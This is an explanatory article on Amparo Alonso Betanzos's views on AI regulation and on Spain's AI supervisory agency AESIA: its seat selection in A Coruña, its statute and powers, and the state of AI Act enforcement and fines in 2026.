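# Amparo Alonso Betanzos on AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency in A Coruña

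## Amparo Alonso Betanzos and her views on supervising AI

Amparo Alonso Betanzos is a Spanish professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at the Universidade da Coruña (UDC) in A Coruña, a city in Galicia, north-west Spain. The city is also the seat of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), the state agency that supervises AI in Spain. At the university she coordinates LIDIA, a laboratory for AI research and development, and she works at CITIC, the research centre for information and communication technologies. Much of her research aims to make machine learning explainable and less energy-intensive. Rivas Núñez (2026), in *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática*, reported in July that this work had won her the José García Santesmases prize, awarded by the Spanish computing society SCIE and the BBVA Foundation.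 The jury cited her contributions to scalable, explainable and sustainable AI, and her attention to qualities that traditional performance measures miss.

She has also advised the Spanish government on AI for years. According to NTNU's *María Amparo Alonso Betanzos*, a profile from the Norwegian university where she holds a second post, she was president of the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2013 to 2021, belonged to the ministry working group that helped draft Spain's 2018 research strategy for AI, and has sat on the government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence since 2020. The Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences made her a corresponding member in 2023. Her reception lecture, which the academy announced in *Inteligencia Artificial verde y responsable* (2024), was on "green and responsible" AI. She was also one of the experts behind HispanIA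 2040, a report on what AI could do for Spain's long-term problems. According to CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 Sets Priorities for Ethical and Sustainable AI* (2025), the report's twelve lines of action include ensuring that AI use follows ethical principles.

### AESIA and the AI Act

AESIA's central task is to supervise how Spain applies the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The regulation sets duties according to the harm a system could do. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the Spanish government's presentation of a bill on the subject, gives examples of the four risk levels. The regulation bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, or software that reads employees' faces and voices to decide who lacks motivation. Companies may offer high-risk systems only under set requirements, because these systems affect matters such as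 hiring, court rulings or school admissions. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a duty to inform the public. Spam filters and similar tools can be used without restrictions.

The agency reports to the ministry for digital transformation. Besides supervision, its work includes training, public awareness and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI systems under controlled conditions before putting them on the market, according to CITIC's *UDC's ICT Research Center welcomes AESIA Director, Ignasi Belda* (2025). The government chose A Coruña in December 2022 from the sixteen candidates recorded in the official gazette (BOE, 2022). In-person work in the city began on 14 February 2025, according to *The AESIA begins its on-site activity in the city of A Coruña* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). In December 2025, Alberto Gago replaced Ignasi Belda, who had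 led the launch since June 2024, as the same ministry announced in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025).

### What she has said about the agency

Her known comments that name AESIA date from November 2023, when her research centre interviewed her about her election to the academy. She said that the sustainability of AI, together with ethics, "is one of the priority lines of Aesia" (CITIC, 2023). She added that this priority helped to put the work of CITIC and its wider network on the world's technology map.

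She also spoke about the seat. She praised the work of the UDC and of the Galician university system as a whole, and the political effort of the city council, the provincial council and the Xunta, the regional government of Galicia. People's excitement at winning the agency, she said, was "noticeable in the street", and she thought this very good news for the region. (The centre's English text has "illusion" here, a mistranslation of the Spanish *ilusión*.)

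Both comments concern what the agency could bring to Galicia and its researchers. She made them fifteen months before AESIA began in-person work in A Coruña, so they express hopes for an agency that had not yet supervised anything. The priority she singled out is also her own field. She was then preparing her academy lecture on green algorithms, which are programs that use fewer resources or help others to do so. She is not known to have said publicly how AESIA should use its powers, or how well it has used them so far.

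She has shared a platform with the agency's director without adding to this. On 29 October 2024 she and Belda took part in a round table at the UDC to launch a book on who should pay for the damage that AI causes. Cátedra Fundación Inade – UDC's *La Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024), the organisers' account, attributes to the speakers as a group the view that neither the risks of AI nor regulation can hold back its advance. The only panellist it quotes is the book's author, and a summary of six people's discussion is too loose to count as her opinion. When Belda visited CITIC in November 2025, she presented her research on responsible AI to him, but the centre's report quotes only Belda and a government delegate. Since April 2026 she has sat on the advisory committee of AESIA's Ideas Lab, a forum on the social effects of AI.

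### Her case for regulating AI

Her views on regulation in general are much better documented. Baena (2026) interviewed her for *Amparo Alonso*, published on 20 October 2026 in Atlántico, a newspaper in the Galician city of Vigo, around the time of her lecture opening a series of philosophy talks. Alonso Betanzos denied that AI is out of control and traced that impression to Hollywood science fiction. She called AI a revolution that reaches customs, companies and daily life, so she wanted "more ethics to regulate companies in research" to ensure that AI is developed without bias and that access to it is democratic.

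Alonso Betanzos spoke for herself, but Gago had made a similar denial as head of the agency a month before. In Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI is running wild and asked for more transparency and responsibility.

In the same interview she described American calls for self-regulation as a danger, and remarked that some people there even want to rename AI "superintelligence". She contrasted three ways of developing AI: under government control in China, by large companies in President Trump's circle in the United States, and by small companies with a focus on ethical regulation in Europe. She said that European law aims to protect citizens' privacy, while some heads of American companies have openly taken a different position. She added that control over personal data also depends on each person's own responsibility,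 and that young people who spend much of their lives on social media see privacy differently from their elders.

A month earlier she had said more bluntly that society must settle "what type of AI we want as soon as possible" and that "we cannot let the technology companies run this", as quoted in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026).

Alonso has contrasted the Chinese, American and European approaches to AI since at least the end of 2021, when she wrote the essay *La inteligencia artificial y la prospectiva*. In it, she described China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 through massive investment and the fusion of military and civilian research, and said the American lead rested on Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. The EU, she wrote, had chosen a "third way" of keeping its research talent and promoting AI that is robust, transparent and open to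 audit, with people at the centre. The threats she listed included autonomous weapons, fake news and images, and biased algorithms that could perpetuate inequality. She also saw an economic use for regulation, writing that a suitable regulatory strategy, together with coordinated investment, would strengthen Europe's companies and laboratories and could put the continent in a leading position.

#### Measurement as a condition of regulation

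Her most developed argument is technical. *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (Alonso Betanzos, Peña and colleagues, 2026) collects expanded versions of talks from a conference that the research foundation Funcas held in October 2025. She wrote the opening chapter. Developers usually judge a model by its predictions, for instance by the share of its positive answers that prove correct. The AI Act, as she reads it, also requires evidence of fairness, transparency, robustness, safety, sustainability and social responsibility. Researchers have produced measures of fairness, mostly for data in tables. She finds no widely accepted objective measures of explainability, accountability, sustainability or users' trust. Developers and regulators therefore lack the tools to audit a system, and because what cannot be measured "can hardly be governed", the law is difficult to apply.

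An experiment from her laboratory shows how much the choice of measure matters. The group wanted to predict whether a user would be abusive in a Reddit forum before that user wrote anything there. The researchers began with a forum on the coronavirus, added the same users' comments from elsewhere on the site, and ended up with 620,673 comments by 25,893 users in 331 forums. An existing language model scored each comment for toxicity. The group's own model then learned one set of numbers for each user and another for each forum, and combined the two to estimate how toxic that user would be in that forum.

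About one interaction in ten in the training data was toxic. A program that labeled every interaction harmless would be right about 90% of the time without catching any abuse, so the researchers rejected plain accuracy as a measure. Instead, they measured the share of toxic interactions their model caught, which was 85%, and the share of harmless ones it correctly passed, which was 81%. A forecast based only on each user's record of past abuse caught 24% of the toxic interactions.

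Even these better measures can't determine how much weight each kind of error should get. At the rates above, if 100 of 1,000 interactions were toxic, the model would flag about 85 of the toxic ones and about 171 of the 900 harmless ones, so about two warnings in three would be false. The chapter treats missed toxic interactions and false warnings as equally important, but a supervisor with a duty to protect users' rights might well weigh them differently.

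Another of her examples is recommendation systems that justify a suggestion, such as a restaurant, with a photograph that suits the particular user. Earlier programs learned to guess which photographs a user had taken. Her group trained its program to rank the photographs directly, which, according to the chapter, substantially reduces computing and energy use, a saving that standard evaluations seldom count. A further example is systems that predict a number for a pair, such as the rating a person will give a product. In undated lecture slides, Alonso Betanzos notes that the usual measures of average error tend to hide bias in such data. She proposes using "eccentricity", the distance between an actual rating and the rating expected from the averages for that person and that product. This measure is meant to reveal when a model does well on average but fails people with unusual tastes.

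Her argument about measurement is strong for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and much weaker for its outright bans. In one example from La Moncloa, a hiring program marks women down because it learned from past hiring decisions. Detecting this is a statistical problem, so the authority and the company need to agree on how to measure the effect. In another, an employer runs software that reads emotions from workers' faces, which an inspector can check without any fairness score.

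#### The argument as a whole

Her talks to business audiences return to the same themes. At a Galician employers' event in November 2024, she asked developers to build ethics into AI, avoid bias and design models that do not need constant retraining, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyzes the future of artificial intelligence at MEET_IA* (2024). On 7 November 2025 she analysed Spain's national AI strategy at a seminar in Santiago de Compostela that the city's archdiocese organised for more than two hundred people. CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) says her presentation covered governance, knowledge, education and values. It attributes the call for "robust governance" to all four speakers, including a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, so the phrase reflects a shared view and shows little about what she would add.

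She has made her case in pieces, in different places and over about five years. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI brings large benefits, for example in medical diagnosis, and also bias, opaque decisions and environmental costs.
2. AI is not out of control, and society must decide soon what kind of AI it wants.
3. Technology companies should not make that decision, and leaving them to regulate themselves is dangerous.
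4. Regulators can hardly enforce requirements that nobody knows how to measure.

Conclusion: ethical rules should bind companies, and regulators need measures with which to audit them.

Her argument depends mostly on her claim about companies, for which she has given the fewest reasons. Newspapers report it as short remarks. Her 2026 chapter comes closest to offering evidence. It describes how Meta ended its outside fact-checking programme and X cut its moderation staff, and says that moderation uses resources companies prefer to spend on other things. It also cites studies that found more complaints of harassment and violent content afterwards. She uses this account to introduce her group's software, but it is still a fair example of companies giving up a voluntary safeguard when they no longer wanted to spend resources on it. However, one example from social media does not establish how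 AI developers in general behave.

Her use of "ethics" in the October interview is also somewhat ambiguous, and could mean legislation, professional codes or conditions on research funding. Since she rejects self-regulation, she presumably wants rules from outside the companies, but she does not say in the interview who should write them or what the penalties should be for breaking them.

### The objection about small firms

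If European AI consists of small companies, as she says, those companies will also bear the cost of European rules. Much of that cost is fixed, because the provider of a high-risk system has to arrange human oversight and supply clear instructions for use however many customers it has. A large American company can spread the expense over enormous sales, but a small European one may have to abandon the product or move elsewhere. Rules that people wanted in order to restrain the largest companies would then protect those companies from competition.

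Her own figures strengthen the objection. The 2021 essay reports that about 97% of small and medium-sized Spanish firms gave their staff no training in information technology, compared with about 77% of large ones. A company without trained staff has to buy legal and technical advice.

Gabriel Macanás, who teaches civil law at the University of Murcia, raised a version of the objection at an October 2024 round table with Alonso Betanzos. He said that Europe was already far behind other powers in developing AI, and that while it is right to protect citizens, this "cannot put us in a non-competitive position". The organisers' account records no answer from Alonso Betanzos, and she is not known to have answered the objection since the AI Act became law.

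In her 2021 essay, Alonso Betanzos asks Europe to reduce its bureaucratic obstacles and its gaps in infrastructure and investment, so that they do not burden companies and force them to look for more flexible places to work. She adds that this has to happen within a regulatory framework that creates a single digital market. For small firms without much data of their own, she suggests networks in which companies share knowledge but not data, with help from Galicia's research centres.

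This answers part of the objection. One set of rules for the whole EU is cheaper for a small exporter than a different set in each country, and a network could share the cost of expertise. But she was writing about general business conditions, before anyone had to comply with the AI Act. She did not estimate what compliance would cost or propose lighter duties for small companies.

Her work on cheaper AI helps with computing costs. In October 2024 she gave a talk on "frugal" AI to start-ups and technology companies in A Coruña. "Innovation doesn't have to be expensive," she told them, as CITIC's *Researcher Amparo Alonso Advocates for Sustainable and Effective AI for Social Development* (2024) reports. Her slides connect frugal AI with wider access to the technology and with technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. A program that needs less computing power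 lowers a small company's bills and may let it compete where it otherwise could not, but it doesn't shorten the documentation. More measures of the kind she calls for could add to that work unless public bodies publish standard tests that small companies can run without designing their own.

The Spanish government's answer is the sandbox, which La Moncloa presents as a way for start-ups and other companies to check their systems before launch. The government promises them a shorter route to the market and an end to regulatory risk. How much the sandbox helps a company of ten people depends on how many places it offers and how much staff time it requires, and La Moncloa's presentation includes no figures for either.

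## How A Coruña was chosen as the seat in 2022

The government chose A Coruña in December 2022, and in November 2023 Alonso Betanzos spoke of the excitement at winning the agency. Royal Decree 209/2022, of 22 March, had let towns and regions compete to host state bodies, as part of a policy of moving some of them out of Madrid. It also created the Consultative Commission, which sets the criteria for each competition, assesses the bids and recommends a city to the cabinet. AESIA was the first body to go through this process.

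The fullest record is BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), which announced the result. It reproduces the Commission's opinion in favour of A Coruña, followed by a longer report by the ministry for economic affairs and digital transformation on the three finalists. The two texts overlap heavily, so their differences are informative.

### From the call to the decision

The cabinet opened the competition on 13 September 2022. The agency had €5 million in that year's budget, and Spain hoped to be the first EU country with an AI supervisor, as esmartcity.es (2022) reported. Two weeks later the cabinet declared the procedure urgent, which halved the deadlines. The Commission agreed its criteria on 29 September, the official gazette published them on 5 October, and candidates had a month to apply.

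A Coruña's city council met in extraordinary session on 21 October. All 25 councillors present, including nine Socialists and nine members of the People's Party, voted to treat the bid as urgent, according to Ayuntamiento de Coruña's *Sesión extraordinaria e urxente do Excelentísimo Concello Pleno* (2022). José Manuel Lage Tuñas, who presented the bid for the city government, said that A Coruña met the criteria better than any other Galician city. Three Galician cities wanted the agency, and under the rules the Xunta, the regional government, was to say which it preferred. Lage Tuñas complained that it had so far avoided committing itself. The Xunta declared its support for A Coruña on 3 November, a few days before the deadline.

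Granada, in Andalusia, had started earlier. Its main institutions backed a bid on 26 July, seven weeks before the competition opened, according to Universidad de Granada's *Las instituciones del Pacto por Granada respaldan la candidatura* (2022). The university was closely involved, and Francisco Herrera, a professor of AI there and the city's councillor for science, took part when the city registered its bid on 4 November (Universidad de Granada, 2022). Universidad de Granada counted about fifty companies supporting Granada, while Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022) gives a figure of 92 companies and other bodies for A Coruña.

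Fourteen bids arrived on time. Onda, in the province of Castellón, and Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, applied after the deadline and blamed a fault in the ministry's online system. The state's digital administration office could not rule one out, so on 14 November the Commission unanimously admitted both bids, but neither reached the shortlist.

The ministry delivered its report on 22 November and placed A Coruña, Alicante and Granada in its top category. On 5 December the Commission recommended A Coruña, unanimously according to esmartcity.es (2022), and the cabinet approved the choice the same day. The minister for territorial policy chaired the Commission, her secretary of state was deputy, and the other eight members were all ministers. Nine of its ten members therefore also sat in the cabinet, which makes the speed less surprising. The procedure had published criteria and a points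 system, but no independent panel.

### Why the seat came before the agency

In December 2022 AESIA did not yet exist. The budget law for that year had authorised the government to promote a law creating it, and the March decree allowed the cabinet to choose its seat in advance. The government wanted to do so to let a cluster of AI companies and specialists begin to form around the future agency. It also argued that, because the agency was part of Spain's EU-funded recovery plan, its location should be chosen with the plan's aims in mind, including territorial cohesion.

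Its remaining reasons concerned time. The budget law called for the agency's creation within the year, the winning city would need time to prepare, and the draft AI Act gave member states three months to name a supervisor. The three-month deadline turned out not to be pressing, since the EU did not adopt the regulation until 2024. The history of the building shows that the city did need time to prepare.

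### How the points worked

The ministry scored each bid on 21 criteria worth up to 87 points in all. Some criteria had several parts, and each part earned between zero and three points:

- 0 if the bid did not mention it
- 1 if the bid mentioned it without supporting data
- 2 if the bid met it
- 3 if the bid met it to an excellent standard

A bid needed more than 69.6 points to be rated "excellent". Transport, the local university system and the candidate's commitments were worth nine points each, and the building was worth six. Unemployment, depopulation and territorial cohesion were worth three each. The ministry gave every candidate full marks for road access and for improving public services because it found no fair way to distinguish between them on either criterion.

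The ministry's scale stopped at three, so a city with a large advantage in one area scored no higher there than any other city with the top mark. The ministry rated transport excellent in both Alicante, whose airport had 172 routes, and Granada, whose airport served nine destinations.

### The case for A Coruña

#### Territorial balance

The Commission put territorial balance first in its detailed assessment. It cited average net income of €11,453 per person in Galicia, compared with €12,269 in Spain as a whole. It also held that A Coruña and Galicia had fewer state bodies than their population and social weight warranted, and that the government should correct this. The ministry's report on A Coruña relies instead on the agency's possible role in cooperation with northern Portugal, including shared test environments for AI. It contains neither the income figures nor the claim about state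 bodies.

Income alone would have favoured Granada, whose bid put its province's average income at €10,463. The shortage of state bodies is a better reason for preferring Galicia, but the Commission did not say how many any region had.

#### The building

Candidates had to offer at least 400 square metres to avoid elimination. A Coruña offered a building of 1,961 square metres, nearly five times the minimum, on a plot of 554 square metres. Alicante's building had about 1,090 square metres and Granada's about 1,074. All three had room for more than the forty or so staff expected at first, so A Coruña's extra space was helpful but not essential.

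The order does not name A Coruña's building. The agency's permanent seat became La Terraza, which the city agreed to hand over on 18 June 2024, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024). That same month, Ayuntamiento de A Coruña (2024) recorded a protocol with RTVE, the national broadcaster, on installing the agency in La Terraza and relocating RTVE's services in the city. Building work was still under way in February 2025, so the first staff moved into the Casa de Veeduría instead, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *La AESIA comienza su actividad presencial en la ciudad de A Coruña* (2025). By September 2026 the agency had its seat in La Terraza, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). Granada had promised a seat that could operate from June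 2023, but this was never tested.

#### The companies

A Coruña's bid listed 731 information technology companies with 5,507 workers, out of 2,897 companies and 18,984 workers in Galicia. It also listed 103 companies working with AI and named large local employers that used it, including the clothing group Inditex and the bank Abanca.

In its summary, the Commission wrote that two digital innovation hubs in A Coruña "generate" 10% of Galician employment. In its detailed assessment, it wrote only that the hubs bring together more than 4,200 companies and organisations, which employ 120,000 people. That is over six times the workforce of Galicia's entire information technology sector, so most of those jobs must be in other industries, and they would exist without the hubs.

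#### The university

The university evidence is the most specific part of the assessment. The Commission described the UDC as the only general university in Spain to combine degrees in computer engineering (with all five specialisms), data science and engineering, and AI. The UDC shares the AI degree with Galicia's other two public universities. The Commission credited the UDC with 74 AI projects since 2012, then listed further projects in data science, high-performance computing, cybersecurity and networks. The further projects add up to 90, so they cannot be a breakdown of the 74.

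Ten research groups follow, starting with Alonso Betanzos's laboratory, LIDIA. The list does not appear to be ranked, and several of the groups work mainly on neighbouring subjects such as databases, computer architecture or software engineering. Neither text names Alonso Betanzos, and the only researcher they name in the assessment of A Coruña is Carlos Gómez, for work on language processing. The document therefore shows that her laboratory helped the city's case, but gives no sign that she took part in the bid herself.

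### Evidence borrowed from the rest of Galicia

The university criterion covered institutions located in the candidate city. Under this criterion, both texts also credit A Coruña with the research centres of the University of Santiago de Compostela, which is in a different city. They list ten institutes, eleven centres of its own, five flagship centres and several shared ones. The UDC's degrees, projects and groups might well have earned the top mark without them.

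The use of regional figures matters more for publications. The criterion concerned publications about AI, but the figures for A Coruña cover Galician science in general, such as 5,957 publications in 2020 and 5.5% of the patents granted in Spain. They don't show how much AI research came from A Coruña, or even from Galicia. The ministry still graded A Coruña "excellent" on this criterion. The evidence on depopulation is also regional, and is largely about the ageing of rural Galicia, which an office in one of the region's main cities would affect only indirectly.

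The ministry was similarly generous to the other finalists. It credited Alicante with a research institute of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, and Granada with Málaga's airport, 130 kilometres away. Counting resources from elsewhere inflated all three assessments, so it is poor evidence of favouritism towards A Coruña.

### The weak points

Unemployment in A Coruña was 10.9% in the third quarter of 2022, below the national rate of 12.67%. The Commission accepted that the city scored lower on unemployment than other candidates. The ministry had called the same criterion "optimal" for A Coruña, but noted that the bid gave no data showing that the agency would reduce unemployment.

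The bid also lacked a detailed forecast of the agency's impact. It gave round figures, such as more than 1,300 jobs and €90 million in investment and funds, without a full analysis. Alicante and Granada both supplied detailed forecasts, and Granada's predicted about 10,000 new jobs in five years.

The omission on costs is more serious. The decree lists three commitments a candidate can make: to hand over a building, to pay the costs of setting up the seat, and to help staff who move. A Coruña offered the building and a generous package for staff, with up to €2,200 per family for dental care, up to €500 towards rent, help with mortgage interest and nursery fees, and Galician classes. It did not mention paying the set-up costs. An unmentioned commitment earns zero on the ministry's scale, so A Coruña should have received at most six of the nine points. The ministry called its commitments "very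 positive". The Commission gave nearly the same reasons, with the same omission, but raised the rating to "excellent".

### A Coruña, Alicante and Granada compared

The published order gives no points totals, and for each criterion it has at most a verbal grade. These are the ministry's grades on the criteria where the three finalists differed most clearly, together with its comparison of their publications:

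| Criterion (maximum points) | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial cohesion (3) | "Optimal" | Very positive | Excellent |
| Unemployment (3) | "Optimal"; 10.9% | Very positive; 19.37% | Excellent; 22.55% in the province |
| Equipment for the seat (3) | Excellent | Highest grade | Very positive |
| AI publications (3) | Excellent; figures for all Galician science | Excellent; 378 papers in ten years from its main university | Excellent; 3,498 papers since 1990 |
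| Enough technology companies (3) | Very positive | Highest grade | Excellent |
| Commitments (9) | Very positive; no money for set-up costs | Very positive; building for 25 years with running costs paid | Excellent; building and up to €1.3 million |
| Impact forecast (3) | No detailed forecast | Included | Included |

The ministry's wording is hard to convert into points. "Optimal" is especially unclear, because the ministry used it for a criterion on which it had just criticised A Coruña's evidence. Still, Granada's grades look better than A Coruña's on cohesion, unemployment, technology companies and commitments, and A Coruña is clearly ahead only on equipment. The grades also leave out a wide gap in research. Granada's university reported more than 185 AI researchers and was the only Spanish university in a 2022 world ranking for AI, in 33rd place.

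The ministry named the best bids in the order Granada, Alicante, A Coruña. This is reverse alphabetical order, so it doesn't show whether the ministry was ranking them.

The Commission explained at length why A Coruña was a good choice, but it did not explain why the city was better than Granada or Alicante, or compare it directly with either in its opinion. The record supports the claim that A Coruña was a strong candidate, but not the Commission's conclusion that it was the best one, unless the state's limited presence in Galicia counted for much more than the three points assigned to territorial cohesion.

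### Granada's challenge

Granada's city council and the University of Granada filed separate appeals with the Supreme Court against the order fixing the seat (BOE, *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023*, 2023). Under the notice, anyone with an interest in upholding the decision had nine days to join the case as a defendant.

The protest was also political. The provincial council and the regional government of Andalusia called the choice "partisan", according to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*. The make-up of the Commission and the lack of published scores left the government open to that charge. Neither proves that party interest decided the choice, and in A Coruña the two main parties had voted together to speed up the bid.

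The court turned down an earlier request from Granada's city council because it saw no risk of an irreversible situation. Granada evidently lost the main case too, since its mayor called the Supreme Court's judgment "unjust" and the agency stayed in A Coruña.

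## What the agency supervises and what it can punish

The government created AESIA by a royal decree of 22 August 2023, more than eight months after A Coruña was chosen as its seat. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) contains the agency's statute. AESIA was meant to supervise compliance with the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Until the Act was in place, the agency was to supervise companies on a voluntary basis, for instance by awarding quality seals.

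### Mission and powers

The statute makes AESIA responsible for supervision, advice, public awareness and training, for public bodies as well as companies. It also lets the agency inspect and impose sanctions, as far as EU law provides for this. The aim is to remove or reduce risks to people's integrity, privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. *Información Institucional*, the agency's description of its work, now names the AI Act as the source of its power to inspect and punish.

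Article 10 of the statute lists twelve powers, most of which are about promoting AI. AESIA may support test environments, train people, help to run AI programmes and encourage cooperation between the state and companies. It may also create a voluntary certificate for private firms, with the stated aim of avoiding overregulation. Only one item covers supervising systems and punishing breaches, and a final one covers any task that later laws may add. The original organisation chart has a similar emphasis. It shows a director, a general secretariat and two subdirectorates, neither of which has inspection in its name. One handles reports and test facilities, and the other handles certification, trends, coordination and training.

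In November 2023, Alonso Betanzos said that sustainability was a priority of the agency, which matches its formal mission. The statute, published two months earlier, gives AESIA the task of promoting energy-efficient AI and the use of AI on environmental problems. This provision lets AESIA support and encourage such work but gives it no energy limit to enforce.

### A secretary of state as president

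The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee in the ministry in charge of digital policy, is automatically president of AESIA. The governing council has nine voting members: the president, the agency's director, four officials from the same ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal, and the digital policy ministry's five votes are enough to do either alone.

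Two advisory bodies jointly propose the outside expert. One is the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, to which Alonso Betanzos belongs.

The statute gives AESIA autonomy in management and "technical independence", which it bases on the skill and professional ethics of the staff. The AI Act goes further and requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. A politician serving as president does not in itself break that rule, and there is no public evidence that a president has interfered in AESIA's work. But AESIA's independence is less protected than that of the data protection agency (AEPD), which is an independent authority by law and whose president serves a five-year term after a vote in Congress. This difference matters most when the state itself uses AI, because AESIA could have to inspect a system belonging to the same government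 that can replace its director.

### Which authority handles which systems

Under the 2023 statute, the health ministry and the medicines agency keep their role in medicines, medical devices and the assessment of new health technology. The labour ministry and the Labour Inspectorate continue to enforce employment law.

A bill on the good use and governance of AI would have settled the rest. The cabinet sent it to Congress on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The government chose to rely on existing supervisors, with AESIA as "arbiter", according to La Moncloa. DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law* (2026) adds that AESIA would also have run the national sandbox.

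| Authority | Its part under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Central role among the supervisors; national sandbox |
| AEPD | Prohibited practices in areas such as migration and identification |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Prohibited practices in the courts and law enforcement |
| Bank of Spain | Financial sector |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | Financial sector and securities markets |
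| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Insurance |

No specialised supervisor on this list covers hiring or education, so AESIA would presumably have supervised AI systems used in those areas. But the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, and AESIA can at most ask the Commission to act.

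### How a case would run

The AI Act and Spanish administrative law together give roughly this sequence:

1. Anyone who believes that a company or public body has broken the AI Act can complain to the supervisor. AESIA can also begin with its own inspection.
2. If AESIA has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. For high-risk systems it can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if these are not enough to judge.
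3. If the system breaks the rules, AESIA orders the company to correct it, withdraw it or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
4. If the company does not comply, AESIA bans or restricts the system in Spain and informs the Commission and the other member states, which can object.
5. A fine needs separate proceedings. AESIA must open these itself, because a complaint alone does not start them, and it must separate the investigation from the decision.
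6. The agency's decision is final within the administration, so a company that disagrees can go to court.

For many companies the order to withdraw a product would hurt more than the fine.

### The fines

The AI Act sets three maximum fines, each as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. The last two columns show the resulting maximums for a small firm with a turnover of €40 million and a large one with €2 billion.

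| Breach | Maximum | Small firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 million | €140 million |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million | €60 million |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €400,000 | €20 million |

This softens the objection that European rules weigh most on small companies, but only for penalties and not for the cost of complying.

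The Spanish bill kept the maximum fine of €35 million for the most serious breaches, according to Economist & Jurist. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI* explains that the bill also classified infringements as very serious, serious or minor, and provided for provisional measures.

### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

Spain's AI law has not passed. On 8 June Congress referred the bill to its economy committee and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The bill was one of 89 government bills still pending when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election on 5 October. It lapsed when parliament was dissolved, according to González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026). Civio's *Estas son las leyes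 en tramitación que caen* (2026) notes that such bills return only if someone reintroduces them and parliament starts over.

The AI Act applies in Spain regardless, but not yet in full. de la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, gives the timetable:

- The bans on prohibited practices have applied since February 2025.
- The first rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.
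- Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or with content that AI has made or altered.
- The EU has postponed the controls on systems that influence access to a job, a public benefit, a loan or a migration permit.

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have let the postponed rules start as late as December 2027. The Commission defends the delay as a way to reduce burdens on companies and avoid legal uncertainty while experts write the technical standards. Alonso Betanzos made a similar point about missing measures, but she used it to argue for developing them and is not known to have asked for a delay.

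Whether AESIA can fine anyone today is less clear than the press suggests. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says it has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. But that chapter requires each member state to write its own rules on penalties, and Spain's were in the bill that lapsed. Law 40/2015, which governs the agency, also requires an act of parliament to define infringements and grant the power to punish them, and AESIA's statute is only a royal decree.

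However, the AI Act is directly binding in Spain and already defines the prohibited practices and the maximum fines. A court might accept that as a sufficient basis for a fine. But a company fined now would have a serious argument on appeal, so "full power" is an overstatement. AESIA's authority to advise and inspect is clearer, because its statute expressly makes it the supervising authority.

There is no public record of AESIA opening or closing a sanctions case.

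### Example: a biased hiring program

Suppose the small firm in the table sells a program that ranks CVs and gives women lower scores. Under the high-risk rules, the firm would have to check its training data for bias, document the program, test it and design it so that people can oversee it. AESIA could demand the test results and compare the scores of similarly qualified men and women. It could then order a correction and seek a fine of up to €1.2 million. AESIA can't enforce these rules yet because the EU has postponed them.

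The answer changes if the program also infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. Emotion recognition at work is banned except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The ban already applies, and the maximum fine for this firm is €2.8 million, though the doubt about Spanish penalties applies here too.

Other authorities don't have to wait. In September 2026 the AEPD sent a warning to a company that was considering a tool to analyse CVs, score them and possibly rank candidates for hiring and internal moves. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), the company had told its staff about the tool but had apparently not started using it. The AEPD told the company to assess the risks, carry out a formal impact assessment before using the tool if those risks could be high, and explain clearly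 to candidates what the tool does. The warning imposed no fine. It was based on data protection law, which covers how a company handles personal data, so a tool could meet those requirements and still rank women unfairly.

Employment law has also required companies, since 5 October 2026, to explain in writing the algorithms that play a part in decisions about a person's employment, González Senosiain reports. The Labour Inspectorate can act against discrimination, and a rejected applicant can sue. So for now, an employer that uses a biased program runs a greater legal risk than the company that built it.

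### Directors, staff and premises

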